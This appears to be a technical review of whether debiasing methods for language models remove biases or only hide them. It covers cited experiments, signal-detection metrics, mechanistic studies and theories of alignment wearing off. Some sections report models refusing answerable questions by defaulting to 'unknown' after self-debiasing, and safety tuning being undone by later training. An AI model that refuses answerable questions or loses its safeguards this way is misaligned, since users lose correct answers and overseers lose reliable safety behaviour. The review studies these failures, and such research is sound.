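Huang and colleagues tested debiasing instructions on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. For judgement biases, they told the models to think carefully, rely only on objective facts and expected outcomes, and consider every option fairly. This instruction lowered average accuracy by 4.4 points, but the effect varied widely between biases. The table shows the three models' average accuracy on some of the biases where it changed most.

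| Bias | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control (overestimating one's influence on events) | 16.5% | 24.2% | +7.7 |
| Framing effect | 17.7% | 24.3% | +6.6 |
| Mental accounting (treating money differently depending on its source or purpose) | 33.4% | 16.8% | −16.6 |
| Disposition effect | 82.4% | 62.8% | −19.6 |
| Hyperbolic discounting (an excessive preference for immediate rewards) | 42.8% | 21.8% | −21.0 |

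Huang and colleagues suggest that the instruction may interfere with valid rules of thumb about time and money, which would be suppression. But they count an answer as accurate if it matches the model's own answer to the control version of the question, and that control answer may be wrong.

Suppose a model puts a product's chance of success at 60%, and at 70% after reading that a rival's product did well. With the instruction, it answers 50% whether or not the prompt mentions the rival. If the control answers came from prompts without the instruction, as seems likely, this answer counts as wrong because it does not match the original 60%, even though the bias is gone. An instruction that merely made the model more cautious would then lower accuracy, especially for biases where most answers already matched the control answers.

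If a matching answer meant no bias, a model that matched 82.4% of the time, the figure for the disposition effect, would have an average bias score between −0.18 and 0.18. But on the same dataset that Huang and colleagues used, the 20 models that Malberg and colleagues tested averaged −0.69 for this bias. Unless the three models here are very different from those 20, a matching answer on this test does not mean an unbiased one.

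The drops therefore show that the instruction changed many answers, but we can't tell from them whether the bias grew stronger, the bias reversed, a rule of thumb was suppressed, or both answers shifted harmlessly. To demonstrate suppression, researchers need questions with a known right answer. For hyperbolic discounting, they could state interest rates that make the later payment clearly better in some questions and the immediate one clearly better in others.

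The instruction about the order of options had a much larger effect, raising a measure called position independence by 40.5 points. The measure is

1 − 2 · |p − 0.5|

where p is the share of answers that pick the first option. A model that picks it 78% of the time scores 0.44, but so does a model that picks it 22% of the time, so the measure can't detect a reversal. Nor is 0.5 the right target for these questions, most of which have more than two options. Choosing at random would give a p of about 0.37 and a score of 0.74, while a model that still favoured the first option half the time would score a perfect 1.

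The new prompt shuffled the options as well as stating that they were in random order. One question asks whether living standards will get better, stay the same or get worse. An optimistic model would pick the first option in the original order because of its content. Shuffling would move that option and lower p, even if the model ignored the statement about random order. Some of the 40.5 points may therefore come from the shuffling.

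### Refusing to answer questions that have an answer

In tests of social stereotypes, Huang and colleagues told the models to use only the given facts and to answer "Unknown" if unsure. This raised accuracy by 5.9 points on ambiguous questions, for which "cannot be determined" is the right answer. The instruction should help on such questions because it suggests the right answer, but the model may then also answer "Unknown" when that is wrong.

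Liu, Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Social Bias for Large Language Models in Open-ended Settings*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on both ambiguous and answerable questions. In one example, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book an Uber, and the model is asked which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. Nothing in the ambiguous version settles this. In the answerable version, the grandson struggles with the app. To reduce bias, they used self-debiasing, a prompt from earlier work that asks the model to remove bias from its own answer. The table gives some of GPT-4o's results on multiple-choice questions. A bias score of 0 means no preference for the stereotyped answer, and a negative score means a preference for the opposite one.

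| Stereotypes about | Bias on ambiguous questions: before | After self-debiasing | Accuracy on answerable questions: before | After self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.308 | 0.000 | 98.2% | 57.2% |
| Disability | 0.084 | 0.004 | 91.1% | 46.4% |
| Nationality | 0.062 | 0.001 | 93.4% | 47.9% |
| Physical appearance | 0.048 | −0.001 | 75.5% | 35.7% |
| Religion | 0.085 | 0.035 | 78.3% | 30.7% |

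Self-debiasing removed almost all the measured bias on ambiguous questions, but accuracy on answerable ones fell by 40 to 48 points. Liu and colleagues attribute the errors to models defaulting to "unknown". The method therefore suppresses something more basic than a rule of thumb, namely the model's use of evidence in the text.

The bias score on answerable questions did not reveal the damage. For age, it went only from 0.010 to −0.010, because the score leaves out every "unknown" answer. For disability it fell from 0.018 to −0.166, and for physical appearance from 0.006 to −0.185, which looks like a reversal of the bias. The cause could still be suppression, if the model answered "unknown" more often when the right answer fit the stereotype. Counting wrong names and unjustified "unknown" answers separately would distinguish reversal from suppression.

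Liu and colleagues' own remedy, composite prompting, uses four worked examples to teach the model to decide first whether the text settles the question, and to give a neutral answer only if it doesn't. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on answerable multiple-choice questions about age to 99.4% and kept its bias on ambiguous ones at 0.011. But when GPT-3.5 had to write short answers, composite prompting lowered its accuracy on answerable questions about age from 90.6% to 60.6%, while self-debiasing lowered it to 85.2%. The examples closely resembled the test questions, so the method may work less well on questions that look different.

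### Stricter or better at logic

A model that learns to answer "invalid" more often will accept fewer fallacies and also reject more sound arguments. Signal-detection analysis distinguishes this from a real improvement. Let H be the share of valid arguments the model accepts and F the share of invalid ones it accepts. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28. Then

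d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ ("d-prime") measures how well the model tells valid arguments from invalid ones, and c measures its tendency to accept arguments (negative c) or reject them (positive c). The figures below are invented.

| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Valid arguments accepted | 90% | 70% |
| Invalid arguments accepted | 50% | 25% |
| Overall accuracy | 70% | 72.5% |
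| d′ | 1.28 | 1.20 |
| c | −0.64 | 0.08 |

The model accepts half as many fallacies, and its accuracy has risen slightly. But d′ has not improved, so the model has become stricter without getting better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. If it had still accepted 90% of the valid arguments, d′ would have risen to 1.96. The small fall in d′ could be sampling noise, since the standard error of the change is about 0.2 with 200 valid and 200 invalid arguments in each test.

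To study belief bias, a researcher can calculate d′ and c separately for believable and unbelievable conclusions. The invented model from the section on measurement accepted 95% of valid and 50% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, and 60% and 10% of those with unbelievable ones. Its d′ is 1.64 for believable conclusions and 1.53 for unbelievable ones, so it is about equally good at logic in both cases. Its c is −0.82 for believable conclusions and 0.51 for unbelievable ones. A good fix would bring the two values of c together without lowering d′. Making the model stricter about everything would raise both values of c and leave the gap between them. Fixed steering vectors that push a model towards one verdict also largely leave this gap.

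People can also become stricter without becoming more discerning. Perez Santangelo and Solovey (2024), in *Author Correction*, summarise a signal-detection study of belief in political statements. People who scored higher on cognitive reflection were slightly more sceptical, but the evidence that they were better at telling true statements from false ones was unreliable. In another experiment by Petty and colleagues, with 120 students, the instruction to ignore the speaker removed the effect of likeability but did not make students respond more to the strength of the speaker's arguments.

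The d′ calculation assumes that the model's internal evidence for "valid" follows two normal curves of equal width, one for valid and one for invalid arguments. If the widths differ, d′ can change just because the model becomes stricter. Researchers who can read the probability a model gives to "valid" can avoid this assumption by calculating AUROC, which doesn't depend on a single cut-off. The d′ formula also fails when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite, so analysts usually adjust such rates slightly.

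### Whether the stock forecasts overshot

Fine-tuning by Gao and colleagues moved Qwen3-32B's weight on a stock's latest monthly return from 0.394 to −0.120. The negative weight is not necessarily an overcorrection, because the right weight for a stock may not be zero. In the same test, the weight for actual monthly returns was −0.048. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2024) also found that actual returns tended to reverse recent weekly returns, while people and GPT-4 both expected those returns to continue.

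The fine-tuned model's weight therefore has the right sign but is two and a half times too large. Uncertainty about the true weight doesn't fully explain the difference. The reported t-statistic of −1.85 implies a standard error of about 0.026, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.099 to 0.003, and the model's −0.120 lies outside it. The model's weight on the month before the latest was also too negative, at −0.062 compared with −0.020 for actual returns.

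The relation between forecasts and outcomes also suggests that the model overshot. If the forecasts were the right size, a stock forecast to return one point more than another would do so on average. The actual difference was 0.136 points (confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.25). Most of the differences between the model's forecasts were therefore unjustified, although the 0.136 figure reflects all the errors in the forecasts, including those unrelated to past returns.

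Even so, the fix cut the error on this measure to about a sixth of its original size. The original weight was 0.442 above the actual one, and the new weight is 0.072 below it. The overcorrection may also come from the training data. If reversals were stronger in the training years than in the test years, the model learned a rule that was right for its training data but too strong for later returns. Running the same regression on the training years would test this.

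The number series give a cleaner test for suppression because the best forecast is known. The latest value is informative when ρ, the share of each value that persists, is high. A model that had learned to give that value too little weight would then make forecasts that vary too little. Rational one-step forecasts have a standard deviation of 20ρ/√(1 − ρ²), which is 26.7 when ρ is 0.8. Fine-tuning lowered the standard deviation of the model's forecasts from 34.5 to 25.9. When ρ is 0.4, the rational standard deviation is 8.7, and the model's fell from 21.3 to 9.5. After fine-tuning, the model therefore relied on the latest value about as much as it should.

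### Controls to run

The basic check is to ask each question with and without the trigger, both before and after the fix. Suppose a model recommends spending 50% of a budget on a promotion, and 70% after reading an irrelevant high number. After the fix, it recommends 40% without the number and 35% with it. The bias has reversed slightly, from +20 points to −5, and the fix has also lowered the model's ordinary answer by 10 points. Comparing only the final 35% with the original 50% would combine the two effects.

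Each bias also needs some items on which the usual shortcut gives the right answer.

| Bias | Item without the trigger | Item where the shortcut is right | Signed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content effect | A syllogism with invented words | A question about what is true, such as where Anne is | Acceptance of believable conclusions minus acceptance of unbelievable ones, at equal validity |
| Extrapolation bias | A series whose latest value equals its long-run average | A series with ρ close to 1 | The model's weight on the latest value minus the best weight |
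| Anchoring | The same question with no number | A relevant number, such as the share that worked best last year | Movement towards the number, or away from it if negative |
| Cue-induced bias | A question with no suggestion | A correct suggestion from a reliable source | Switches to the suggested answer minus switches away from it |

If accuracy falls on the items in the third column, the fix has suppressed the shortcut. For cues, this check would detect a model that had learned to avoid whatever the user suggests.

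A negative signed score is evidence of reversal only if the score was positive before the fix, since some models start out with the opposite bias. A fix that overshoots on half the items and falls short on the rest may have an average score of zero, so the developer should also check the scores item by item.

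## Checking whether the bias is gone or only hidden

A model can pass every control for overcorrection and still have its old bias. The fix may work only on prompts like the ones the developer used, and the bias may return when a user rephrases the question or another company trains the model further. Repeating the test the model already passes cannot reveal this masked bias, so researchers need different kinds of tests.

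### Seven tests, from easy to hard

Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model to label syllogisms "valid" or "invalid" regardless of how believable their conclusions are. Seven further tests would show how far the correction extends. They are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest, but a fix can fail an easier test and pass a harder one.

1. New items. The developer keeps the prompt and the logical forms but changes the words. A model that passes has not just memorised its training examples.
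2. New wording. The prompt asks whether a speaker has proved the point, without using the word "valid". Passing shows that the correction doesn't depend on a particular phrase.
3. New answer format. The model rates the argument from 0 to 100 or explains its verdict in writing. Passing rules out a fix that only changed the probability of the word "valid". People can fail this test too, since trained participants showed no belief bias in written explanations but still showed it on a rating scale.
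4. New subject area. The arguments concern tax law or drug trials instead of animals. Passing shows that the model has learned something that applies beyond one kind of content.
5. A different bias with the same supposed cause. If belief bias comes from relying too heavily on prior beliefs, confirmation bias should shrink as well. Passing supports both the fix and the theory about the cause. Failing is harder to interpret, because the two biases may have different causes.
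6. Open-ended or multi-step use. The model summarises a long report that contains a believable fallacy, and nobody mentions logic. Passing shows that the model applies the correction without a reminder.
7. Further unrelated training. The developer tunes the model on computer code, for example, and repeats the other tests. Passing shows that later training doesn't easily overwrite the correction.

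### How far the published fixes have got

Some fixes fail even on data similar to the data used for training. In *Bridging Expectation Signals* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 forecasts from a rational rule that gives fixed weights to earlier expectations and to two kinds of news. The model's biases shifted but did not disappear. Gao and colleagues had more success with a larger model and 30,000 examples.

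A fix for one bias can also make another worse. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports tests of four methods on ten models, scoring stereotypes about gender, profession, religion and race separately. Reducing one kind of stereotype often changed the others, sometimes for the worse. Raj and colleagues' revision procedures did better, reducing bias by up to 14.8 points on kinds of stereotype left out of training.

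There is little evidence on whether corrections survive further training, and most of it concerns social bias or other skills. *GRADIEND* (2025) reduced stereotypes in several small models and then fine-tuned them on pronoun puzzles. The improvement disappeared in GPT-2 but lasted in DistilBERT. In most of the other models, the fine-tuning reduced bias by itself, so it is hard to tell whether their corrections lasted. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) compares a model's accuracy at the end of its reasoning training with its accuracy after a round of instruction tuning. Models that had trained repeatedly on the same solutions tended to lose accuracy. Researchers could test bias corrections the same way.

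| Fix | Hardest test passed | Failed or not tried |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on rational forecasts (Gao and colleagues) | New items: new number series, and later years of the same stock index | Not tried on other wordings or tasks |
| Steering syllogisms with a task-difference vector (Bertolazzi and colleagues) | New items, built from the same ten sets of terms | Nothing harder tried |
| Steering syllogisms with a fixed vector (Valentino and colleagues) | New wording, in one model | One of three models lost ten points on another deduction task |
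| Discounting biased raters (Horter and colleagues) | Anchoring questions from another dataset, with a small gain | Accuracy stayed below the 50% expected from guessing |
| Fine-tuning on syllogisms with invented words (Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi) | New subject matter: real words, and arguments with more premises | Further training not tried |
| Fine-tuning on a search for counterexamples (Jhaveri and colleagues) | A new task, in the larger of two models | No significant gain on that task in the smaller model |
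| Bayesian teaching (Qiu and colleagues) | New subject area: shopping over several rounds | Further training not tried |
| Consistency training (Chua and colleagues) | Different biases: seven of eight other cues | No gain on the order of options |
| Guided revision of stereotypes (Raj and colleagues) | Different biases: kinds of stereotype left out of training | Further training not tried |
| Weight changes against stereotypes (*GRADIEND*) | Further training, in DistilBERT | Lost after further training in GPT-2 |

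Nobody seems to have corrected a reasoning bias, trained the model on something unrelated and then tested for the bias again.

### Prompts that leave the old pattern in place

Prompting a model doesn't change its weights, so any bias in them remains for the next prompt. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, measured how much of a model's bias remains when it is prompted. They gave four models sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, and had each model choose which person the pronoun refers to. An occupation's bias score is how much more often a model chooses it when the pronoun is male than when it is female. The researchers scored each model first without instructions, using the probabilities it gave to possible continuations, and then with multiple-choice prompts. Across 40 occupations, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or higher in every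 model.

They then tried several debiasing prompts. The table shows some of the results for Llama 3 8B as the average size of the bias, regardless of direction.

| Prompt | Average bias | Correlation with the bias before prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, no debiasing | 27.8% | 0.98 |
| With an added debiasing instruction | 25.8% | 0.96 |
| Model explains possible stereotypes, then answers | 29.0% | 0.97 |
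| Neutral placeholders first, then the original terms | 5.7% | 0.69 |
| Statement that *all* people in an occupation defy the stereotype | 18.1% | −0.62 |
| Statement that *most* people in an occupation defy the stereotype | 9.3% | −0.47 |

The first two debiasing prompts barely changed the bias. The placeholders removed most of it in this model, but the correlation with the original bias was still 0.88 in Llama 3 70B, 0.93 in Falcon 40B and 0.95 in Mistral 7B. Telling the model that all flutists are men and all drummers are women overcorrected, reversing the pattern. Accuracy on sentences that fit the stereotype fell from 98.4% to 80.5%.

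A prompt can remove much of the bias and still leave a high correlation. If it cut every occupation's score by 90%, the correlation would be 1. In Llama 3 70B, the plain multiple-choice prompt cut average bias from 22.0% to 9.9%, yet the correlation was 0.94. The correlation shows whether the remaining bias has the same pattern as the original, while the average shows how much remains. Discouragingly, the first two debiasing prompts changed neither the pattern nor the amount of bias in Llama 3 8B.

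Instruction tuning also left the pattern mostly intact. Mistral's average bias fell from 40.9% in the base model to 34.1% in the tuned one, and the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.99. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) calls prompt-based debiasing superficial because its results vary across settings.

These are social biases, and the sentences test a narrow skill. A developer could run the same check for reasoning biases by scoring many items with and without the debiasing prompt. If the same items show the most bias both times, the prompt has probably weakened the bias without replacing the process behind it.

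### Direct and indirect questions

Many models give unbiased answers when a question is obviously about bias. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), Bai, Wang and colleagues tested such models less directly by adapting a psychology test that measures how quickly people pair groups with ideas. In the adapted version, the model receives a shuffled list of words about careers and families and writes a name, such as Ben or Julia, next to each one. Giving every career word to Ben and every family word to Julia scores 1, the reverse scores −1, and an even split scores 0. Models with little bias on direct tests still made stereotyped pairings.

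Apsel and Jones repeated the test on newer models, with and without extended reasoning, in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). Across 15 stereotypes, reasoning cut Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before answering, scored 0.13, and GPT-4.1, which does not, scored 0.41, though reasoning may not explain the whole gap because these are different models. Scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed.

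A second experiment used words such as "cause" and "restore". People rate both as neutral, but "cause" usually appears near bad things and "restore" near good ones. The models paired these words with bad and good things in the same way, and reasoning made no significant difference. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning reduces only associations that developers have trained models to avoid. Developers have worked on stereotypes for years but have hardly worked on most reasoning biases, so the gains that reasoning brings on stereotype scores may not carry over to reasoning biases.

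Researchers could also test for belief bias without asking the model whether an argument is valid. They could have it grade two students' essays that contain the same fallacy, one with a believable conclusion and one with an unbelievable conclusion, and compare the marks. A model that had only learned how to answer questions about validity might still give a higher mark to the essay with the believable conclusion.

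### The right label and the wrong answer

A model can also describe the evidence correctly and then ignore it. *DERELAB* tests this with conversations about invented things, so models cannot rely on remembered facts. A conversation might include the claim that members of some class usually have a property, and later an exception. After each new fact, the model has to answer whether the original conclusion still holds, then whether the fact strengthened or weakened it.

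When a new fact should have overturned a conclusion the model had accepted, GPT-5-mini correctly labeled the fact as weakening the conclusion 95.4% of the time but changed its answer only 20.3% of the time. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. Part of this gap may come from ordinary usage, in which evidence can weaken a conclusion without overturning it, although the task's rules make the unchanged answer wrong.

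The order of the two questions mattered even more. When models had to label the evidence first, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy on weakening facts fell from 97.0% to 26.4%. The high score had apparently depended on answering the other question first, so it is weak evidence that the model understood the effect of the new fact all along. A mixture-of-experts Gemma model had shown no confirmation bias in the original order, but with the order reversed, it was 25.9 points more accurate on supporting facts than on contradicting ones. Its apparent lack of bias had come from the test's layout, so a developer who tested a fix in only one order could wrongly conclude that the bias was gone.

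Longer reasoning helped some models. Qwen3-32B's gap on rules with exceptions fell from 67 points to less than one when its thinking mode was on. GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering, but its gap on the same rules was 67 points. Kraishan found no general benefit across four model families. On business decisions involving six biases, reasoning models were about as biased as their non-reasoning counterparts, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce bias. Telling models to restate every number in the prompt reduced anchoring on all five test items, but with so few items this could be chance (p = 0.057). Reasoning therefore seems to help more when the model can check each step against stated rules, as in syllogisms, than when it must make a judgement.

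### Separating validity from plausibility

Activations can show whether a fix has changed anything besides the answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues computed one vector for validity, by subtracting a model's average activation for arguments it judged invalid from its average for arguments it judged valid. They did the same for plausibility, using single statements that the model judged true or false. They then compared the directions of the two vectors, u and v, by their cosine similarity:

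cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A similarity of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the similarity ranged from 0.48 to 0.64. Validity's similarity to two unrelated concepts, harmlessness and being a broader category, was between −0.17 and 0.13. Across ten models and several prompts, a higher similarity went with a larger content effect (p = 0.017).

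Some of that correlation may come from the method. Because the researchers grouped arguments by the model's own verdicts, a biased model's "valid" group contains extra believable conclusions, which pulls the validity vector towards plausibility. Step-by-step reasoning helps test this because it greatly reduced the content effect across the models. The similarity between the two vectors did not change significantly (p = 0.625), and adding the plausibility vector still flipped verdicts on validity. Reasoning seems to have improved the models' answers without separating the two concepts inside them.

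If a fix separates validity from plausibility in the model, the similarity between their vectors should fall towards that of unrelated concepts, and adding the plausibility vector should no longer change the model's verdicts on validity. The model should still distinguish plausible statements from implausible ones, because it needs to do so whenever someone asks what is true.

Bertolazzi and colleagues describe their own steering vector as disentangling the two concepts. It reduced the content effect, but it adds the same amount, αd, to the activation for every argument. At the layer where they add it, the validity vector for a given set of arguments becomes

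(μ_valid + αd) − (μ_invalid + αd) = μ_valid − μ_invalid

which is what it was before. The vector might still separate the concepts in later layers, but the researchers don't report their similarity after steering. Their results are therefore equally consistent with a better final answer and an unchanged confusion underneath.

### Removing a mechanism or wrapping it

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied whether fine-tuning removes a mechanism or only hides it. They used small models whose skills they had built in or taught from scratch. One model could count how often a certain letter appeared in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count a second letter, using strings in which the two counts always differed by the same number. If the second letter always appeared two more times than the first, the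 model could count the first letter and add two.

They called such a small adjustment on top of an existing skill a wrapper. Removing a few weights or neurons, or training the model a little further, could bring the old behaviour back. They found similar results in a language model trained on simple children's stories. For belief bias, a wrapper would correct the verdict in late layers but leave validity and plausibility confused in earlier ones.

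Several studies from 2024 also found that fine-tuning left much of the original model intact. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), preference tuning made GPT-2 less toxic, but the vectors that promoted toxic words barely changed. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), three tuned models kept track of objects with the same circuit (a set of connected components that does one job) as their base model, but did so more effectively. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites such work as a sign that current fine-tuning mostly makes shallow edits, and warns that further training might easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

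Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, objected that earlier studies had mostly chosen tasks the base model could already do, so fine-tuning had little new to add. They fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters on arithmetic that the base models did badly. Connections between components changed two to three times as much as the components themselves, and new circuits appeared. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) also reports a more distributed change in Llama-3.1-8B, where four groups of neurons together reduce toxicity.

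The disagreement remained in November 2026, when *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) listed reports that fine-tuning strengthens a circuit, wraps a capability or bypasses it. Which of these happens may depend on what the base model can already do. If it can judge validity but relies on believability, a small adjustment may be enough to correct its answers, but if it can't judge validity, training has to build that ability. Finding a new circuit doesn't show that the old one is gone, because the two could operate side by side.

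The closest thing to a test on a corrected reasoning bias is Tsvilodub and colleagues' work on the flight-booking models, but they did not check whether the old shortcut was still available. A researcher could check this with Jain and colleagues' method, by pruning small parts of the corrected model, or training it briefly on ordinary text, and seeing how quickly the bias returned. If it came back much faster than a model without the bias could learn it, the original mechanism had probably survived.

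### When a hidden bias is good enough

A fix may have removed a bias rather than hidden it, even if developers have tested it only on new items. Training on one kind of cue sometimes carries over to others, as consistency training did to seven other kinds.

For some uses, it doesn't matter whether the bias remains inside the model. A hospital might use a model only to turn treatment statistics into a recommendation, and never change the prompt template or the weights. If the model shows no framing effect on thousands of new cases in that template, the hospital gains little from knowing how the model would answer in a chat. The hospital still has to watch for changes in the kinds of cases it sees.

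Replacing the model also requires new tests, and some fixes would have to be redone. Huang and colleagues found that steering vectors built for one model did not work on another, and a fine-tuned correction applies only to the weights the developer trained. A company that runs a public chatbot needs at least the tests with new wordings, formats and subjects, because its users will supply all three. A developer that publishes its model's weights should also test the model after further training, since other people will tune it for purposes the developer can't foresee.

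## Whether a bias's origin predicts which fix will hold

In their cross-tuning study, Itzhak and colleagues found that a model's biases persisted whichever instruction data they tuned it on, so they suggest correcting biases during pretraining instead of afterwards. Their suggestion could be extended into a rule that post-training cannot durably fix a bias a model acquired in pretraining, but better tuning can remove a bias that earlier tuning introduced. A developer who trusted this rule would find out where a bias came from before choosing how to fix it.

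A fix may never work, or it may work at first and wear off with further training. The rule covers both kinds of failure. Most of the theory concerns the second kind, but most tests of bias corrections check only whether the fix works at first.

### Why pretraining might win

The simplest reason is the amount of training text. Llama 3.1 70B was pretrained on about 150,000 times as much text as the proofs that Morishita and colleagues added. But volume alone predicts little, because recent examples count for more than old ones. After Baines and colleagues taught a model a charter, 164 new examples were enough to make it mostly stop following the charter.

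A better reason is that tuning may reuse what the model learned in pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues cite LIMA, a study in which 1,000 high-quality instructions brought out strong abilities in a base model. The model must already have had those abilities, since so few examples could hardly have taught them. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) also cites two 2025 studies of safety training, by Maini and colleagues and by Sam and colleagues, as evidence that behaviours from pretraining are hard to remove with post-training.

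Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, examined reuse with an artificial language whose rules they controlled. Each symbol could expand into any of several pairs of lower symbols, over four levels, so every sequence had a hidden tree, much as a sentence has a grammar. They trained small models on the whole language and then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of the rules. If pretraining offers m alternatives per symbol and fine-tuning keeps n of them, their results fit these rules for the time a model needs at level ℓ:

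time to learn the rules in pretraining ∝ m^(ℓ+1)

time to drop the deleted rules in fine-tuning ∝ n^(ℓ/2)

With m = 6 and n = 3, learning the top level takes 216 times as long as learning the bottom one, but dropping rules at the top takes only about five times as long. Luo and colleagues think this is because fine-tuning reuses the structure the model already has.

The fine-tuned models soon almost never produced the deleted rules, but when a text used those rules, they still interpreted it correctly and predicted what came next. They lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training. Similarly, in a test on real text, a model that had learned English and French stopped writing French well before its hundredth step of English-only tuning. Until about step 100, it recovered its French at once when French text returned. After that, it relearned French much less easily. Larger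 code-writing models showed the same gap between producing and understanding only in some cases.

Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss of the underlying ability to random noise that builds up in the weights. The time needed to suppress a behaviour grows as one over the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, but the time needed to lose the ability grows as one over the square of the learning rate. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth therefore makes suppression take 10 times as many steps and forgetting 100 times as many. Developers who tune briefly and at a low learning rate, to protect a model's other abilities, are the most likely to suppress an old bias without removing it. Longer training could remove the bias, but the noise would also degrade useful abilities that the tuning data don't exercise.

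### The elasticity theory

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a theory of why tuning wears off. It starts from the link between prediction and compression: a model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits. They treat a trained model as a single code for three sets of data at once. D₁ is the pretraining text, D₂ is the much smaller tuning set, and D₃ is a still smaller set from some later training. Let k be the size of D₁ divided by that of D₂, and l the size of D₃ divided by that of D₂. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses the first two sets, the main theorem states that, for very large k and very small l,

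dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". As later data arrive, the model's fit to the tuning data changes roughly k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the soft spring, which stands for the small tuning set, much further than the stiff one. They call the resulting tendency to return to pretrained behaviour elasticity.

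The theorem depends on strong assumptions. It treats the model as compressing all its data together, so the order of training doesn't matter. In practice the order matters a great deal, because otherwise tuning data that made up one part in 150,000 of the total would barely affect the model. The theorem also requires the three datasets to be independent and the probabilities of their texts to follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution. Ji and colleagues name the Pareto assumption as the theory's main limitation.

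The paper also has a problem with the sign of γ. It defines γ as log M minus the compression rate, where M is the number of possible text segments and a lower compression rate is better. A rising γ should therefore mean better compression, but Ji and colleagues interpret it as worse compression. The theorem gives the ratio of the two changes, and the evidence that tuning wears off must come from their experiments.

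The first experiment tested resistance, the claim that models are harder to move away from their pretrained state than back towards it. Ji and colleagues tuned three Llama base models on each of three datasets and saved three checkpoints from each run. They then trained earlier checkpoints to imitate later ones, and later checkpoints to imitate earlier ones. Training backwards gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, by 0.1% to 30%. But more predictable text also gives a lower loss, so if earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable answers, training backwards would look easier even without any pull towards pretraining.

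The second experiment tested rebound. Ji and colleagues tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe replies, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models tuned on more positive or safe examples started out better, but they declined faster, fell below the others and then levelled off. This does not fit the theorem, in which a larger tuning set acts as a stiffer spring and should change less, although the decline resembles a stretched spring snapping back.

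Larger models also dropped faster at first, as did models with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining by comparing checkpoints of one small model, TinyLlama, after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. This is their most direct evidence that the volume of pretraining matters, but a better-trained model may simply learn faster from any examples, including the ones meant to undo its tuning.

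Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, tested whether certain training examples pull a tuned model back towards its base model. They tuned two chat models further on 3,000 harmless instructions, choosing examples with either the largest gradients or moderate ones. The large-gradient examples left Llama-3.1-8B closer to its base model (a divergence of 0.51 compared with 0.68) and further from its original tuned version (0.14 compared with 0.06). These examples were mostly questions with short answers, unlike a chat model's usual long replies, so the style of the data may explain the shift. The evidence that their gradients pointed towards the base model was modest and came only from the last layer.

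### A pull in both directions, and a lasting trace

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain rebound without referring to pretraining at all. They follow S, the probability that a model gives the kind of answer its tuning aimed for. In the simplest case, where the answer is one token and training on one token doesn't affect the others, a small training step changes S by

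ΔS = η · S(1 − S) · [(q₊ − q₋) · p − S · Σq₊² + (1 − S) · Σq₋²]

Here η is the learning rate, p is the distribution of answers in the new training data, q₊ is the distribution of the model's answers of the intended kind, and q₋ is the distribution of its other answers. The first term in the brackets is the pull of the new data. The other two make up the rebound, which generally lowers S when it is high and raises it when it is low.

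The rebound is stronger when the model has a single stock answer, because the sum of squared answer probabilities is then 1, compared with 0.1 for ten equally likely answers. Suppose S is 0.9, the new data are unrelated to the behaviour, and the unintended answers are spread evenly over ten options. The bracket is then −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89 with one stock intended answer, and −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08 with ten equally likely ones. Varied training examples should therefore make a correction last longer.

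Huang, Chen and Dong tested this with refusals of harmful requests. They trained some models on a single fixed refusal and others on refusals in up to ten styles, then trained all of them on ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. Starting from the same level of safety, the models that had learned fewer styles lost it faster. The team also found rebound in both directions. Models tuned to give harmful advice returned to normal after a few training steps on good advice, much as safe models became unsafe after tuning on unsafe replies.

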